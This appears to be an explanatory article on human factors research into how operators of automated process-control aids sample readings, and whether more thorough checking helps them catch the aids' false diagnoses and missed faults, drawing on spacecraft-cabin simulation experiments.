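# Information sampling and the detection of automation errors

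## What does an operator sample, and how is it measured?

In research on automation, information sampling means looking up information about the state of a system, such as by reading a gauge, calling up a flow rate, opening a trend graph or going back to the original image. People who supervise automated equipment do this to check whether the process is running as it should and whether the computer that advises them is right. The subject belongs to human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Most experiments on sampling use simulated process control, and others come from aviation, air traffic control and driving. Researchers ask whether people who look at more of the available readings are more likely to notice when an automated system names the wrong cause of a fault or gives no alarm at all. To find out, they need a record of what people looked at, which is harder to obtain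 than a record of their mistakes.

### Watching a process that runs itself

In supervisory control, a machine runs the process while a person watches and steps in when something goes wrong. Pilots work this way with an autopilot, as do operators of chemical plants, where control loops hold temperatures and pressures steady for hours without intervention. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* (2017), a review of the subject, follows Lisanne Bainbridge, an early writer on automation, in describing two general kinds of task left for the operator, monitoring and taking over. These tasks conflict, because the operator has to stay alert through long periods when nothing happens and then fully understand the situation at short notice.

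A large plant produces more readings than one person can follow, so designers add an aid, an automated system that raises alarms, offers diagnoses or recommends actions to a person who decides. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, give car navigation, image-based assistance in surgery and diagnostic aids in process control as examples. They grade such aids by how much of the work is automated, using a scheme that divides any task into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing a response and carrying it out. A plain warning light supports the analysis a little, a message that names the fault supports it more, and an aid that also recommends the repair supports the choice of response. As long as a person makes the final decision, that person is responsible for checking the aid's output. The check relies on raw data, which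 are the readings or other source material from which someone can work out independently whether the output is correct.

### Two functions, two ways to fail

A diagnostic aid in a control room usually has two functions. The alarm function alerts the operator that something needs attention, and the diagnostic function names the cause and often proposes a sequence of actions. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) distinguishes between them. The distinction matters because the two functions call for different kinds of checks at different times.

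When the aid gives no alarm, the operator has no specific claim to test and can catch a missed fault only by checking readings unprompted. An operator who relies on the alarm may fail to respond to a fault because the aid did not report it, which is an omission error. When the aid does give an alarm, the operator has a specific diagnosis to check, such as a blocked oxygen valve, and a limited set of readings that bear on it. The danger then is a false diagnosis, in which the fault is real but the aid names the wrong cause. Following the aid's advice when it is wrong is a commission error.

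An alarm can also sound when nothing is wrong. Researchers have studied such false alarms extensively in simple warning systems. They distinguish compliance, which is acting when the warning comes on, from reliance, which is taking no precautions while the warning stays off. Bahner and her co-authors borrow these terms for comparison. Commission errors resemble misplaced compliance, and omission errors resemble misplaced reliance. The experiments on sampling mostly omit false alarms and examine missed faults and false diagnoses.

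Bahner and colleagues scored both omission and commission errors. Participants in their experiment had to click on an icon to confirm that the system was in a critical state, whether or not the aid had alerted them. The researchers scored an omission error if the aid missed a fault and the participant had not clicked the icon by the time some reading passed the outer boundary of its target range. They scored a commission error if the participant sent the wrong repair order that the aid had suggested. Such counts are easier to interpret with a control group like the one Manzey and colleagues added, which diagnosed the same fault without an aid. That group's errors give an estimate of how often people get the fault wrong for reasons unrelated to automation.

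### Complacency and automation bias

Two concepts dominate explanations of these errors, and researchers have not always distinguished them from each other or from the errors themselves.

Definitions of complacency generally share three elements, according to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019), which develops a questionnaire on the subject: a person monitors an automated system, monitors it less often than some norm requires, and performs badly as a result. The same paper notes that researchers have often measured complacency by a missed fault or a slow response, which makes it circular to then explain the missed fault by complacency. Defining complacency only as monitoring automation less than a stated standard requires, whatever the outcome, avoids this problem. Under that definition, a complacent operator may go months without an error because the aid happens to be right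 every time, and someone who meets the standard in full may still make one. Experiments can then test whether less monitoring leads to more errors, though researchers disagree about where to set the standard.

Automation bias is using an aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Mosier and Skitka introduced the concept in 1996, describing the aid's output as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, *Misuse of automation*, 2010). A later paper by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick traced commission errors to two possible sources. A person may never look for the information that would confirm or refute the aid's output, or may find it and discount it because the computer has already given an answer.

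The first of these sources is hard to distinguish from complacency. An operator who accepts a diagnosis without opening a single gauge has monitored less than any reasonable standard requires, and has also used the aid's output instead of searching for information. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) draws this conclusion, treating complacency and automation bias as different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both. The second source, discounting, is not complacency, because the operator did look. A measure of sampling can therefore support or undermine complacency as an explanation, but it does not capture a good part of automation bias.

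### A spacecraft cabin as a laboratory

Most of the evidence comes from versions of one program, the Cabin Air Management System, which Hockey and colleagues built to study how stress affects complex work. A research group at the Berlin Institute of Technology has used the automated version, AutoCAMS, and its revision, AutoCAMS 2.0, for a series of experiments on automated aids.

The screen represents the life-support system of a spacecraft. In version 2.0, five subsystems control oxygen, nitrogen (and with it the cabin pressure), carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity, and in normal operation they keep every value within its target range automatically. Nine malfunctions can occur, all in the oxygen or nitrogen subsystem, including blocked, leaking or stuck-open valves, defective sensors and a defective mixer valve. When the system detects a fault, a master alarm turns red and a counter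 starts to show the time since the fault began. The participant has to identify the cause and choose the matching repair order from a maintenance menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the participant controls the affected subsystem by hand. If the order was right, the alarm then turns green and automatic control resumes; otherwise the alarm stays red and the participant continues manual control until a correct repair is complete.

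The aid in these experiments is AFIRA, the Automated Fault Identification and Recovery Agent. Manzey and colleagues compared three versions of it. The simplest displays a diagnosis and leaves the rest to the participant. The next adds a list of actions for the participant to carry out. The most automated version also performs the actions once the participant has confirmed the diagnosis and the plan. All three give the same diagnosis for the same fault, and participants can check it against the same raw data.

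Those data are the levels in the gas tanks, the flow rates through the valves and a history graph for each of the five subsystems. None of them is always visible. To see a tank's level, the participant clicks on the tank, and the value appears for 10 seconds.

The participant also has two side tasks. One is to check the carbon dioxide value every 60 seconds and type it into a field. The other is to click a "communication link" icon as fast as possible when it appears, which happens at unpredictable moments, roughly twice a minute in version 2.0 and about once a minute in the version that Bahner and her co-authors used. These tasks compete for the participant's attention, as many tasks do in a real control room. Without them, a participant might check every reading out of boredom. The side tasks are essential to the design if Parasuraman and Manzey are right that complacency occurs under multiple-task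 load, when manual tasks compete with the automated one.

The participants were paid engineering students, mostly in their twenties, with 24, 56 and 88 in the three experiments described here. They had hours of training, in which they learned to find the faults without an aid, and in the two experiments with version 2.0 they also took a test before using AFIRA. In each experiment, the experimenters told them that AFIRA could fail and warned them to check it. A low level of sampling in these studies therefore cannot come from ignorance of the procedure or from a belief that the aid was infallible by design. The simulation cannot show how closely students on their second or third day resemble operators with ten years in the same plant.

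### Turning looks into numbers

On an ordinary instrument panel every gauge is always visible, and a glance leaves no record. When the readings are hidden, a person must click to see each one, and the software logs which readings they open, when, and in what order. The 10-second limit prevents people from opening all the gauges at the start of a session and watching them without clicking again.

People may well look at less information in AutoCAMS than they would on a panel with every value visible, because clicking takes more effort than glancing and a hidden value cannot attract attention when it changes. The simulation is therefore better suited to comparing groups or individuals under the same conditions than to estimating how much real operators sample.

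For the alarm function, Bahner and colleagues counted clicks per minute during the last 120 seconds before each fault, while the aid was reporting nothing wrong. More clicks indicated less complacency toward the alarm. The measure is crude because ten clicks on one gauge count the same as one click on each of ten gauges, and some clicks may belong to the carbon dioxide task, which requires a reading every minute. Click rates can show that one group looked more often than another, but not how many clicks would have been enough, because a fault that has not yet appeared could turn up in any of several places.

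For the diagnostic function a standard is available, because a stated diagnosis determines what there is to check. The researchers derived it from a task analysis, in which they worked out for each malfunction which readings an ideal operator would consult to test the diagnosis. The relevant parameters are all the readings useful for checking a given diagnosis, and the necessary parameters are the smallest subset that settles whether it is right. Every AutoCAMS malfunction has its own pattern of symptoms, and the number of necessary parameters depends on how many other malfunctions look similar. In version 2.0, the easiest faults require two readings and those of medium difficulty require three or four. The hardest require two readings and two test interventions, because two possible causes produce the same readings and the participant has to act on the system and watch how it responds to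 tell them apart.

The verification score is the share of such a set that a person looked at before accepting the diagnosis:

relevant score = relevant parameters opened ÷ all relevant parameters

necessary score = necessary parameters opened ÷ all necessary parameters

The relevant and necessary scores both run from 0 (no check at all) to 1 (a complete check). For the hardest faults, the necessary score also counts the two test interventions as steps. Only steps taken between the alarm and the decision count. Manzey and colleagues counted from the master alarm to the first repair order, while Bahner and colleagues started when the participant confirmed the alarm. Bahner's team reported the relevant score, Reichenbach's team reported the necessary score, and Manzey's team reported both in the first of their two experiments. Because the two scores have different denominators, a score of 0.60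 in one paper and 0.90 in another may describe equally careful people.

Verification time, a rougher measure than these scores, is the number of seconds from the master alarm to the first repair order, right or wrong. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, it ended when the participant confirmed or vetoed AFIRA's diagnosis. Fault identification time runs until the participant sends the correct order, so the two times differ only when the first order is wrong, as when a participant accepts a false diagnosis. A long verification time may mean that the participant was thinking carefully or was busy typing in a carbon dioxide value. Manzey's team therefore also measured the time spent per reading opened, which is closer to how long a participant considered each value.

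Where the instruments stay visible, as they do in most cockpits and cars, researchers track eye movements instead of clicks. A camera records the direction of gaze, and software identifies fixations, the short pauses, typically a few tenths of a second long, in which the eyes rest on one spot. The analyst assigns each fixation to an area of the display, such as a single instrument, and then counts the fixations or adds up their durations. *Eye-Tracking Characteristics* (2024) uses recordings of this kind in supervisory control tasks to judge whether an operator trusts an automated agent too much or too little, which requires a further inference from where people look to what they believe about the machine.

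### One diagnosis, scored by hand

Suppose, for example, that an alarm goes on and the aid reports a blocked oxygen valve. The task analysis lists four relevant parameters for this diagnosis: the oxygen flow rate, the oxygen tank level, the history graph for cabin oxygen and the nitrogen flow rate. Only the first two are necessary. If the flow is low and the tank level is steady, the valve is blocked. If the flow is low and the tank level is falling, oxygen is leaking out before it reaches the flow meter.

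The operator opens the oxygen flow rate, the oxygen graph and the nitrogen flow rate, then sends the repair order for a blocked valve. These readings include three of the four relevant parameters, for a relevant score of 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75, and one of the two necessary parameters, for a necessary score of 1 ÷ 2 = 0.50. The relevant score overstates how well the operator checked the diagnosis, because low oxygen flow, falling cabin oxygen and normal nitrogen flow fit a leak just as well as a block. The operator did not open the one reading that would have distinguished them.

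Other ways of checking the same diagnosis come out as follows.

| Readings opened before the repair order | Relevant score | Necessary score |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen flow, oxygen graph, nitrogen flow | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Oxygen flow, tank level | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| All four, and the temperature graph as well | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The operator in the second row opened exactly the readings the diagnosis required, but gets only a partial score on one measure and a perfect score on the other. In the third row, opening the temperature graph changes neither score. Neither measure includes a penalty for opening readings irrelevant to the fault, so an operator who opens every reading gets full marks.

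The necessary score is also coarse. With two necessary parameters, a single check can only score 0, 0.50 or 1.00, so an average of 0.95 over ten such faults may mean nine complete checks and one half-finished one. If the half-finished check is the one on the false diagnosis, the operator can still miss the error despite the high average. One of the hardest faults requires two readings and two interventions. An operator who opens both readings but skips both interventions scores 0.50, even though the log shows every necessary gauge open.

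### What a click leaves open

A click proves that a value was on the screen for up to 10 seconds. Researchers have to infer whether the participant read it, understood it or compared it with the diagnosis, and the participant may have been looking at the carbon dioxide field during that time. Eye tracking is more direct because it records where people look, but a fixation on a gauge does not prove that they registered its value. Some people look at a reading that contradicts the aid without taking it in, a failure that the literature calls "looking but not seeing". Fixations can also miss information that people did take in, because people detect movement and colour in their peripheral vision. An instrument they never looked at directly may therefore still have influenced them.

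Because of its time window, the verification score also misses readings taken just before the alarm. A participant who opened the oxygen tank two seconds before the alarm may sensibly not open it again because they still remember the value, but the score counts that reading as unsampled. A low score is therefore good evidence that someone did not carry out the prescribed check after the alarm, but weaker evidence that they lacked the information.

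Clicks and fixations do not show how much weight a person gave a reading after noticing it. Someone who saw that the tank was emptying and decided that the gauge must be faulty leaves the same log as someone who never noticed. To separate such cases, Reichenbach and colleagues had the aid, AFIRA, give a false diagnosis at the end of the session and stopped the simulation as soon as the participant had followed or rejected it. They then asked participants which diagnosis AFIRA had proposed, which readings they had opened to check it, and how the critical readings related to one another, because the relation between two values distinguishes similar faults. Together, the answers and the click log sort commission errors by origin. If the participant did not open all the necessary readings, the check was incomplete. If the participant opened them all but cannot report what they showed, the check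 took place without awareness. If the participant can report the contradiction but followed the aid anyway, the case counts as discounting.

The sorting depends on memory, so a participant who briefly noticed the contradiction but forgot it before the questions came would be put in the wrong category. The method also works only once per person, because anyone who has answered such questions knows what the experimenters are looking for. For the earlier alarms in a session, when the aid was right, the click log is the only evidence.

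## Do people who check more catch more wrong diagnoses?

In three experiments by the Berlin group, the people who caught a false diagnosis had checked the aid more thoroughly than the people who followed the diagnosis. In a fourth, the researchers found no significant difference between these groups. All four used the spacecraft cabin simulation, and in each the aid diagnosed a series of faults correctly before it named a wrong cause. The experiments differ in how many people followed the false diagnosis and in which readings counted towards the verification score.

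### False diagnoses in training

The first of these experiments, published in 2008, tested whether people check an aid more carefully after seeing it fail during training than after only hearing that it can. Bahner and colleagues summarise a 2006 conference paper that appears to describe the same experiment. One group encountered false diagnoses while learning to use the aid, and a control group only heard that failures might occur. In the test phase, the first group checked the aid's new diagnoses more thoroughly than the control group did. They did not open more readings when the aid was reporting nothing, so their extra caution extended only to the function that had failed.

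Manzey and colleagues had only 24 participants, five of whom (21%) followed the false diagnosis. These errors were associated with low sampling, but the researchers concluded that checking too little can lead to a commission error but doesn't always.

That conclusion makes sense because confirming a diagnosis requires every necessary reading, while a single reading that does not fit is enough to reject it. Someone who opens only one of two necessary gauges may open the one that exposes the error, and someone who opens neither may still reject the diagnosis out of suspicion. Incomplete checking therefore makes people less likely to catch a false diagnosis, but they can still catch it.

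The researchers decided who saw the aid fail, so the increase in checking was an effect of the training. It is harder to tell whether the training also reduced commission errors, because there were only five, and the difference between the two groups would be reliable only if nearly all of them fell in one group.

### Missed faults in training

Bahner and colleagues then repeated the procedure with a different kind of failure. During training, one group worked with an aid that missed two of ten faults, and the experimenter told them after each 20-minute unit which faults they had overlooked. The other group's aid reported all ten. In both groups, every diagnosis the aid gave during training was correct. The researchers recruited 24 students and excluded one for not following the prescribed fault-detection procedure.

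The test phase lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid reported and diagnosed the first nine correctly, as well as the 11th and 12th. It missed the 10th and 13th and misdiagnosed the 14th.

Experiencing missed faults made people watch the system more closely between alarms, but it didn't change how thoroughly they checked diagnoses or how often they followed the false one. The 23 participants can therefore count as one sample when relating checking to commission errors. Seventeen of them (74%) sent the wrong repair order that the aid suggested, despite the warnings in training. The aid had already missed two faults in the session by then, though not everyone had noticed.

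The researchers compared the two groups' behaviour during the first nine faults, before the aid made its first mistake of the test phase. The six people who later caught the false diagnosis had opened an average of 89% of the relevant parameters (a verification score of 0.89), while the 17 who later followed it had opened 49%. This gap of 40 percentage points is large, but an average over six people is imprecise. The paper's test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19 to 61 points, so it is fairly clear that the people who caught the error had checked more, but uncertain how much more.

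When the aid gave the false diagnosis, about 80% of the people who followed it had skipped part of the check. The other 20%, three or four people, followed it even though they had opened every reading they needed to prove it wrong.

### A night without sleep

The Berlin group's next experiment examined operator fatigue. Earlier work by Hockey and colleagues had suggested that tired operators use less demanding strategies and sample less information, which would make them easier to mislead. But people who know they are tired may take more care to avoid mistakes.

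Thirty-two engineering students each completed two sessions a week apart, one from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. and the other from 4 to 8 a.m., after they had been awake for more than 20 hours. The researchers told them to get up at 8 a.m. on the day of a session and had them wear a device that recorded their movements to check that they did. The researchers excluded people with an extreme preference for late hours, who might have coped unusually well at night.

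Each session had five 40-minute blocks with six faults each. Participants worked without the aid in the first and last blocks and with it in the middle three. For half of them, the aid only displayed a diagnosis, and for the other half it also carried out the repair, though this made no difference to the number of errors. In the fourth block of the second session, after giving each participant 36 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a false one for an additional fault. Sixteen participants had their second session during the day and 16 at night.

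As expected, lack of sleep made participants feel sleepier, with average ratings of 4.67 at night and 2.44 by day on a scale from 1 (wide awake) to 7 (almost asleep). They also reacted more slowly in a simple reaction-time test, taking 309 milliseconds at night and 293 by day. But they checked the aid more at night, opening 97% of the necessary parameters before accepting a correct diagnosis, compared with 92% by day, and spending 22.7 seconds on the check instead of 19.6.

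The difference in errors was much larger. Seven of the 16 people who received the false diagnosis during the day followed it, compared with one of the 16 who received it at night.

Only one error occurred at night, too few for a comparison within that condition, so the researchers looked more closely at the 16 people in the day condition. When the false diagnosis appeared, the nine who caught it had all opened every necessary parameter, while the seven who followed it had opened 61.5% on average. Over all the faults they handled with the aid in that session, the nine averaged 94.9% and the seven 75.5%. The seven had also checked less and less as the session went on, while the nine remained careful.

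The session averages include the false diagnosis, so they exaggerate how much the two groups differed beforehand. The researchers analyzed the three blocks with correct diagnoses and the false diagnosis. If these four points count equally, those who caught the false diagnosis averaged about 93% before it, and those who missed it about 80%. The gap is then 13 points rather than 19, in a group of 16 people.

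### Equal checking, unequal results

The clearest exception comes from the first of Manzey and colleagues' two experiments. They gave 42 students one of the three versions of the aid, 14 to each version, while another 14 worked without an aid throughout. The schedule resembled that of the sleep-loss experiment, but each person completed only one session. It had five blocks of six faults, with the aid available in the middle three blocks. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a false one.

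Eighteen of the 42 people with an aid followed its wrong diagnosis. The errors were spread fairly evenly over the three versions (six, seven and five). Without an aid, 13 of 14 people diagnosed the same fault correctly. People with this training could therefore usually identify the fault themselves, and most of the errors in the aided groups came from having the wrong answer on the screen.

Manzey's team compared the 18 participants who erred with the 24 who did not and found no significant difference in the share of necessary parameters they opened. Eleven of the 18 had opened every parameter they needed to see that the aid was wrong. The two groups did differ in how long they spent on each reading once the readings contradicted the aid, which suggests a difference in attention that the count of readings does not capture.

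Earlier summaries of this work make the relation between checking and catching errors look more uniform than it was. In 2010, Reichenbach and colleagues wrote that the group's previous experiments, apparently including this one, showed that people who erred had been more complacent than people who caught the error. They added that up to 50% of those who erred had looked at all the information they needed. In the full 2012 report, the figure was 11 of 18 (61%), and the two groups did not differ in their checking of necessary parameters.

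### The four results together

The table lists the comparisons. Percentages are the average share of parameters opened, and the third column shows the set of parameters the researchers used.

| Experiment | Followed the false diagnosis | Parameters scored | Faults covered | Opened by those who caught it | Opened by those who followed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False diagnoses in training | 5 of 24 | – | – | More | Less |
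| Missed faults in training (Bahner and colleagues) | 17 of 23 | Relevant | Nine earlier faults | 89% | 49% |
| Sleep loss, day condition | 7 of 16 | Necessary | All faults with the aid, including the false diagnosis | 94.9% | 75.5% |
| Sleep loss, day condition | 7 of 16 | Necessary | False diagnosis only | 100% | 61.5% |
| Sleep loss, night condition | 1 of 16 | Necessary | – | Too few errors to compare | Too few errors to compare |
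| Three versions of the aid (Manzey and colleagues) | 18 of 42 | Necessary | False diagnosis only | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The 49% in the second row and the 61.5% in the fourth are based on different sets of readings, so the people who erred in the study by Bahner's team may have checked the earlier diagnoses better than 49% suggests. The score still separates them from the people who caught the error, but we can't tell from it how far they fell short of an adequate check.

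The choice of measure may also help explain why the relation is strong in one study and absent in another. People can differ more in how many relevant parameters they open than in how many necessary ones, because some relevant parameters are optional. In the experiment with three versions of the aid, participants opened on average 93.5% of the necessary parameters while the aid was reliable. When almost everyone scores near the maximum, the scores are of little use for predicting who will catch an error.

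This explanation is incomplete. In the sleep-loss experiment, participants in the day sessions also checked more than 90% of the necessary parameters on average, using the same version of the simulation, yet the difference between the groups still appeared. The error rates were also almost identical, at 44% in the day sessions of the sleep-loss experiment and 43% across the three versions of the aid. One comparison is based on 16 people and the other on 42, so chance could explain much of the disagreement.

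The high error rate in the study by Bahner's team also does not show that people who check less miss more wrong diagnoses. That experiment had the least checking and the most errors, but it also used an older version of the simulation and scored a different set of readings, and its false diagnosis came after two missed faults. Any of these differences could have raised the error rate.

### From averages to chances

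People who caught the error had checked 89% of the readings, and people who missed it had checked 49%. These figures don't show that an operator who checks 89% of the readings will probably catch the next wrong diagnosis. They describe how much people had checked, given that they caught or missed the error, whereas a plant manager needs to know the chance of catching an error given how much someone checks. To calculate that, one has to know how many people at each level of checking caught the error and how many missed it.

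In the experiment with three versions of the aid, 18 people followed the false diagnosis. Of these, 11 had made a complete check and seven had not. The published comparison does not include the corresponding count for the 24 people who caught the false diagnosis. Three possible values for that count lead to very different conclusions.

| People who caught the error after a complete check | Chance of catching it after a complete check | Chance of catching it after an incomplete check |
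|---|---|---|
| All 24 | 24 of 35 (69%) | 0 of 7 (0%) |
| 21 of 24 | 21 of 32 (66%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| 15 of 24 | 15 of 26 (58%) | 9 of 16 (56%) |

A complete check is essential in the first row and makes almost no difference in the last. The first row is hard to reconcile with the published result, because a difference that clear would almost certainly have been statistically significant. The second row is compatible with it. If 21 of the 24 had checked everything, a complete check would have more than doubled the chance of catching the error, but a standard test on the counts would still have missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.07). The lack of a significant difference in this experiment is therefore weak evidence that checking is useless.

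In all three rows, 11 people made a complete check, opening every necessary reading, and still followed the false diagnosis. At most 24 people made a complete check and caught the error, which is at most 69% of the complete checkers in this sample.

The same reasoning gives a range for the day condition of the sleep-loss experiment. All nine people who caught the false diagnosis had made a complete check. The seven who followed it averaged 61.5% of a complete check, so at most four of them could have opened everything. Between nine and 13 people therefore made a complete check, and nine of them (69% to 100%) caught the error. The other three to seven people made an incomplete check, and none of them caught it.

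A manager would need to know what share of the people who check all the necessary information still make the error. Manzey and colleagues report that only a minority did in the two 2008 experiments. In the study by Bahner's team, that minority was at least a third, because three or four people erred after a complete check and only six people caught the error at all.

These counts suggest that a person who checks incompletely is likely to miss a false diagnosis, and that a complete check improves the odds of catching it, though the experiments leave uncertain by how much. They do not show that each additional reading adds a fixed amount to the chance of detection. The value of a reading depends on whether it contradicts the diagnosis on the screen, and two people with the same score may have skipped different readings.

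Each participant also met only one critical false diagnosis, so the researchers could record whether someone caught it but not how often that person would catch such errors. Suppose that ten operators have the same habits and each has a 70% chance of noticing a wrong diagnosis. On a single trial, about three of them will miss it. Chance therefore puts some careful people in the group that missed the error and some careless people in the group that caught it, which tends to make the relation between habits and detection look weaker than it is. Using only one false diagnosis also makes the result depend on which fault the experimenters chose. A false diagnosis that conflicted with the first gauge most people open would have produced fewer errors than one that conflicted only with the last.

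### Does the checking cause the catching?

Even a reliable correlation between checking and detection would not show that checking leads to detection, because noticing an error may lead people to check more. A person who opens a gauge and sees a value that does not fit will probably open others to find out why. Someone who has rejected the aid's diagnosis and is looking for the real cause keeps adding to the checking score until the first repair order. A high score during the false diagnosis can therefore result from having noticed the error, which could explain part of the gap between 100% and 61.5% in the sleep-loss experiment.

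Bahner's team found that people who caught the aid's wrong diagnosis had already been checking more than the others over the first nine faults. The aid's diagnoses were all correct at that stage, so no contradiction could have prompted the extra checks. A momentary lapse when the last alarm sounded is also unlikely to explain the misses, because the people who erred had been checking less from early on.

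Even though the result was predicted in advance, a lasting trait, most obviously skill, could still explain it by leading people both to check more and to notice more. A participant who understands the system well knows which readings separate a leak from a blockage, so they will open more of the right ones and interpret them better. Manzey and colleagues cite an experiment with pilots that is consistent with this explanation. When a failure was present, experts gave more attention to the cues that revealed it, and more attention to those cues was associated with more accurate decisions. This result does not show whether the attention or the expertise produced the better decisions.

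The unaided group in the Manzey team's experiment provides some evidence against skill as the main explanation. If 13 of 14 people with the same training could diagnose the fault by themselves, most of the 18 who followed the aid must have been able to do so too. At the unaided rate of one error in 14, the 42 aided participants would have made about three errors. This estimate is rough, because with a group of 14 the true unaided error rate could be as high as a third. All participants had also passed the test before the experiment. A more direct check would be to compare the aided participants who later erred with those who didn't on their accuracy in the first block, before they had the aid. If both groups had been equally accurate, skill could hardly explain the later difference.

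Another possible explanation is general diligence. Some students may have taken the whole task more seriously, so they clicked more and made fewer mistakes. If so, those who caught the false diagnosis should also have opened more readings between alarms than those who missed it. Bahner and colleagues found no such difference. A sample of 23 is too small to settle the question, but the result favours an explanation specific to how people handled diagnoses over a general tendency to work hard.

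### What the changes in condition add

The best way to tell whether checking itself reduces errors, rather than the traits of the people who check, is to change how much people check and see whether errors change too. Sleep loss roughly did this. The researchers balanced the order of the sessions, so people did not choose whether they met the false diagnosis at night or by day, and there was no reason to expect the night group to be more skilled. Sampling was higher at night, and errors fell from seven by day to one at night.

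The experiment therefore shows that the night condition reduced commission errors, though the comparison rests on only eight errors in all. It does not show that the extra sampling caused the reduction, because the condition also changed several other things. Participants rated their workload and effort higher at night and took longer over each check. Their responses in the communication side task slowed as the session went on, which suggests that they were giving up some performance there to protect the main task. The Berlin group proposed that people who felt tired compensated by working more carefully, and that active checking may also have helped them stay awake. It cited research in which sleep deprivation made people less willing to take risks. More careful people might open more gauges, but they might also read each gauge more attentively, and closer reading could reduce errors even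 if opening more gauges had no effect.

The sizes of the two changes do not show which was responsible. The increase in average sampling from 92% to 97% could have reduced errors from 44% to 6%, even though it looks too small, because an average can conceal a larger change among a few people. By day, the people who erred checked much less than the others. At night, sampling remained high throughout. If sleep loss mainly affected those who would otherwise have cut their checks short, the five-point rise could reflect a large improvement among the people at risk of error. The night condition would then have removed the incomplete checks, which had always ended in an error in the day condition.

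The two figures also come from different comparisons. The sampling averages include every participant in both conditions, but only for correct diagnoses. The errors come from one false diagnosis, which each participant saw in only one of the conditions. These numbers don't show whether the participants whose sampling rose most at night were the ones who caught the false diagnosis because they sampled more.

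Other experimental changes produced a similar pattern. In the 88-person experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, people who had already seen the aid fail checked more and made fewer commission errors, although seeing a failure also lowered their trust in the aid. When Bahner's team exposed people to missed faults in training, neither the checking of diagnoses nor the number of commission errors changed. In experiments so far, checking and detection have either changed in the same direction or not changed at all, as one would expect if checking contributed to detection.

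A stricter test would change only the checking and keep people's sleep, training and experience the same. For example, the software could block half of the participants from sending a repair order until they had opened every necessary reading, while the other half chose whether to check. Giving each person several false diagnoses, for faults with different symptoms, would allow researchers to estimate individual detection rates instead of recording a single success or failure. If the participants who had to check caught more of the errors, the checking itself would be the cause. If they did not, the earlier differences would have to come from how people who check voluntarily approach the readings they open.

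## Does checking between alarms catch the faults an aid fails to report?

When an aid misses a fault, nothing prompts the operator to check. The screen looks almost unchanged, and the only sign of trouble may be one reading that has begun to drift. To catch the fault in time, the operator has to look at that reading, or another that the fault affects, while everything still seems normal.

How often people look and where they look therefore both matter. Suppose a leak shows on one tank gauge for 60 seconds before the cabin pressure leaves its safe range. An operator who opens that gauge every minute will always have the leak on screen in time. If the operator opens it every three minutes, the chance is about one in three. Someone who opens only the oxygen graph may never see the leak, however often they open it.

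Some faults are also much easier to notice than others. Gawron (2019), in *Is Something Wrong?*, describes a 1968 simulator study by Vreuls and colleagues in which autopilots failed during the final approach. Pilots missed 39 of the 216 failures (18%) in which the autopilot stopped working, but only 5 of the 216 (2%) in which it made the aircraft drift. Without a caution light, they took an average of 15.7 seconds to notice that the autopilot had stopped and 7.2 seconds to notice a drift.

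Incident reports suggest that distraction is a common reason for not looking. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) summarises Jones and Endsley's analysis of 143 aviation incidents reported between 1986 and 1992. They classified errors of situation awareness, meaning gaps in what people knew about their task and surroundings. Failure to monitor was the largest category, and its most frequent cause was distraction by another task, ahead of over-reliance on automation. Such reports cannot show how often distracted crews noticed the problem anyway, so measuring that requires an experiment.

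### Practice with missed faults

The second Berlin experiment compared a group that had encountered, during training, faults the aid missed with a group that had only been told the aid could fail.

Between alarms, participants who had experienced missed faults averaged 19.06 clicks per minute, compared with 14.43 for those who had only received the warning. The test statistic that Bahner and colleagues report implies a 95% confidence interval for the difference of roughly zero to nine clicks per minute, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

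The difference in omission errors was larger. The percentages below come from the paper, and the counts are calculated from them. The counts add up to fewer than 23 people because the percentages leave out a few participants at each fault.

| Training | Overlooked the first missed fault | Overlooked the second missed fault |
|---|---|---|
| Met missed faults | 2 of 11 (18.2%) | 2 of 11 (18.2%) |
| Received a warning only | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2 of 9 (22.2%) |

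The warning alone did little to prepare people for the first unreported fault. By the second, the two groups were almost equal, which Bahner and colleagues take as further evidence that experiencing a failure changes behaviour. Eight people in the warned group had not noticed the first unreported fault by the scoring deadline, but they could still have discovered it later as the readings got worse. The other group's error rate stayed the same, which suggests that the warned group did not improve just because the second fault was easier to spot.

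It is less clear that the extra clicks helped. The group trained with missed faults had also practised finding faults without an alarm, with feedback from the experimenter. They may have learned what an unreported fault looks like in its first seconds, which would help them even if they opened no more readings than the others.

### Did the people who caught it click more?

Bahner and colleagues found no significant difference between people who caught the first fault the aid failed to report and people who overlooked it, either in their clicks between alarms or in how thoroughly they checked diagnoses. If more clicking led to more catches, the people who caught the fault should have clicked more. In the same experiment, the researchers did find a large difference between people who caught a false diagnosis and people who didn't.

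The lack of a difference in click rates is weak evidence about whether checking works, because the comparison included only about 11 people who caught the fault and 10 who missed it. Judging by the spread of click rates implied by the paper's statistics, groups this small would have an 80% chance of revealing a difference only if it was about seven clicks per minute, which is more than the whole effect of the training.

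A smaller difference probably existed. Nine of the 11 people who caught the fault had encountered missed faults in training, compared with two of the 10 who overlooked it. People with that training clicked more on average, so from this imbalance alone, those who caught the fault should have averaged about three more clicks per minute than those who overlooked it. A difference of that size could easily go undetected in such a small sample.

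A raw click count also doesn't show which readings a person opened. The reported click rates come from the periods before the first nine faults, so they describe a person's habits, but whether someone caught the first fault the aid missed depended on whether they opened an affected reading in the short time before it became critical.

A better test could use the click log to measure, for each missed fault, how long each participant took to open a reading that the fault disturbed. Researchers could then separate people who never had the evidence on screen from people who had it and did nothing. Without this analysis, the experiment shows that practice with missed faults reduces omission errors, but not how much of the benefit comes from looking more.

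### Lessons that stay with one function

The extra caution did not carry over to diagnoses, where participants in both groups opened about 60% of the relevant parameters. In the earlier Berlin experiment, false diagnoses in training had likewise affected only how participants checked diagnoses.

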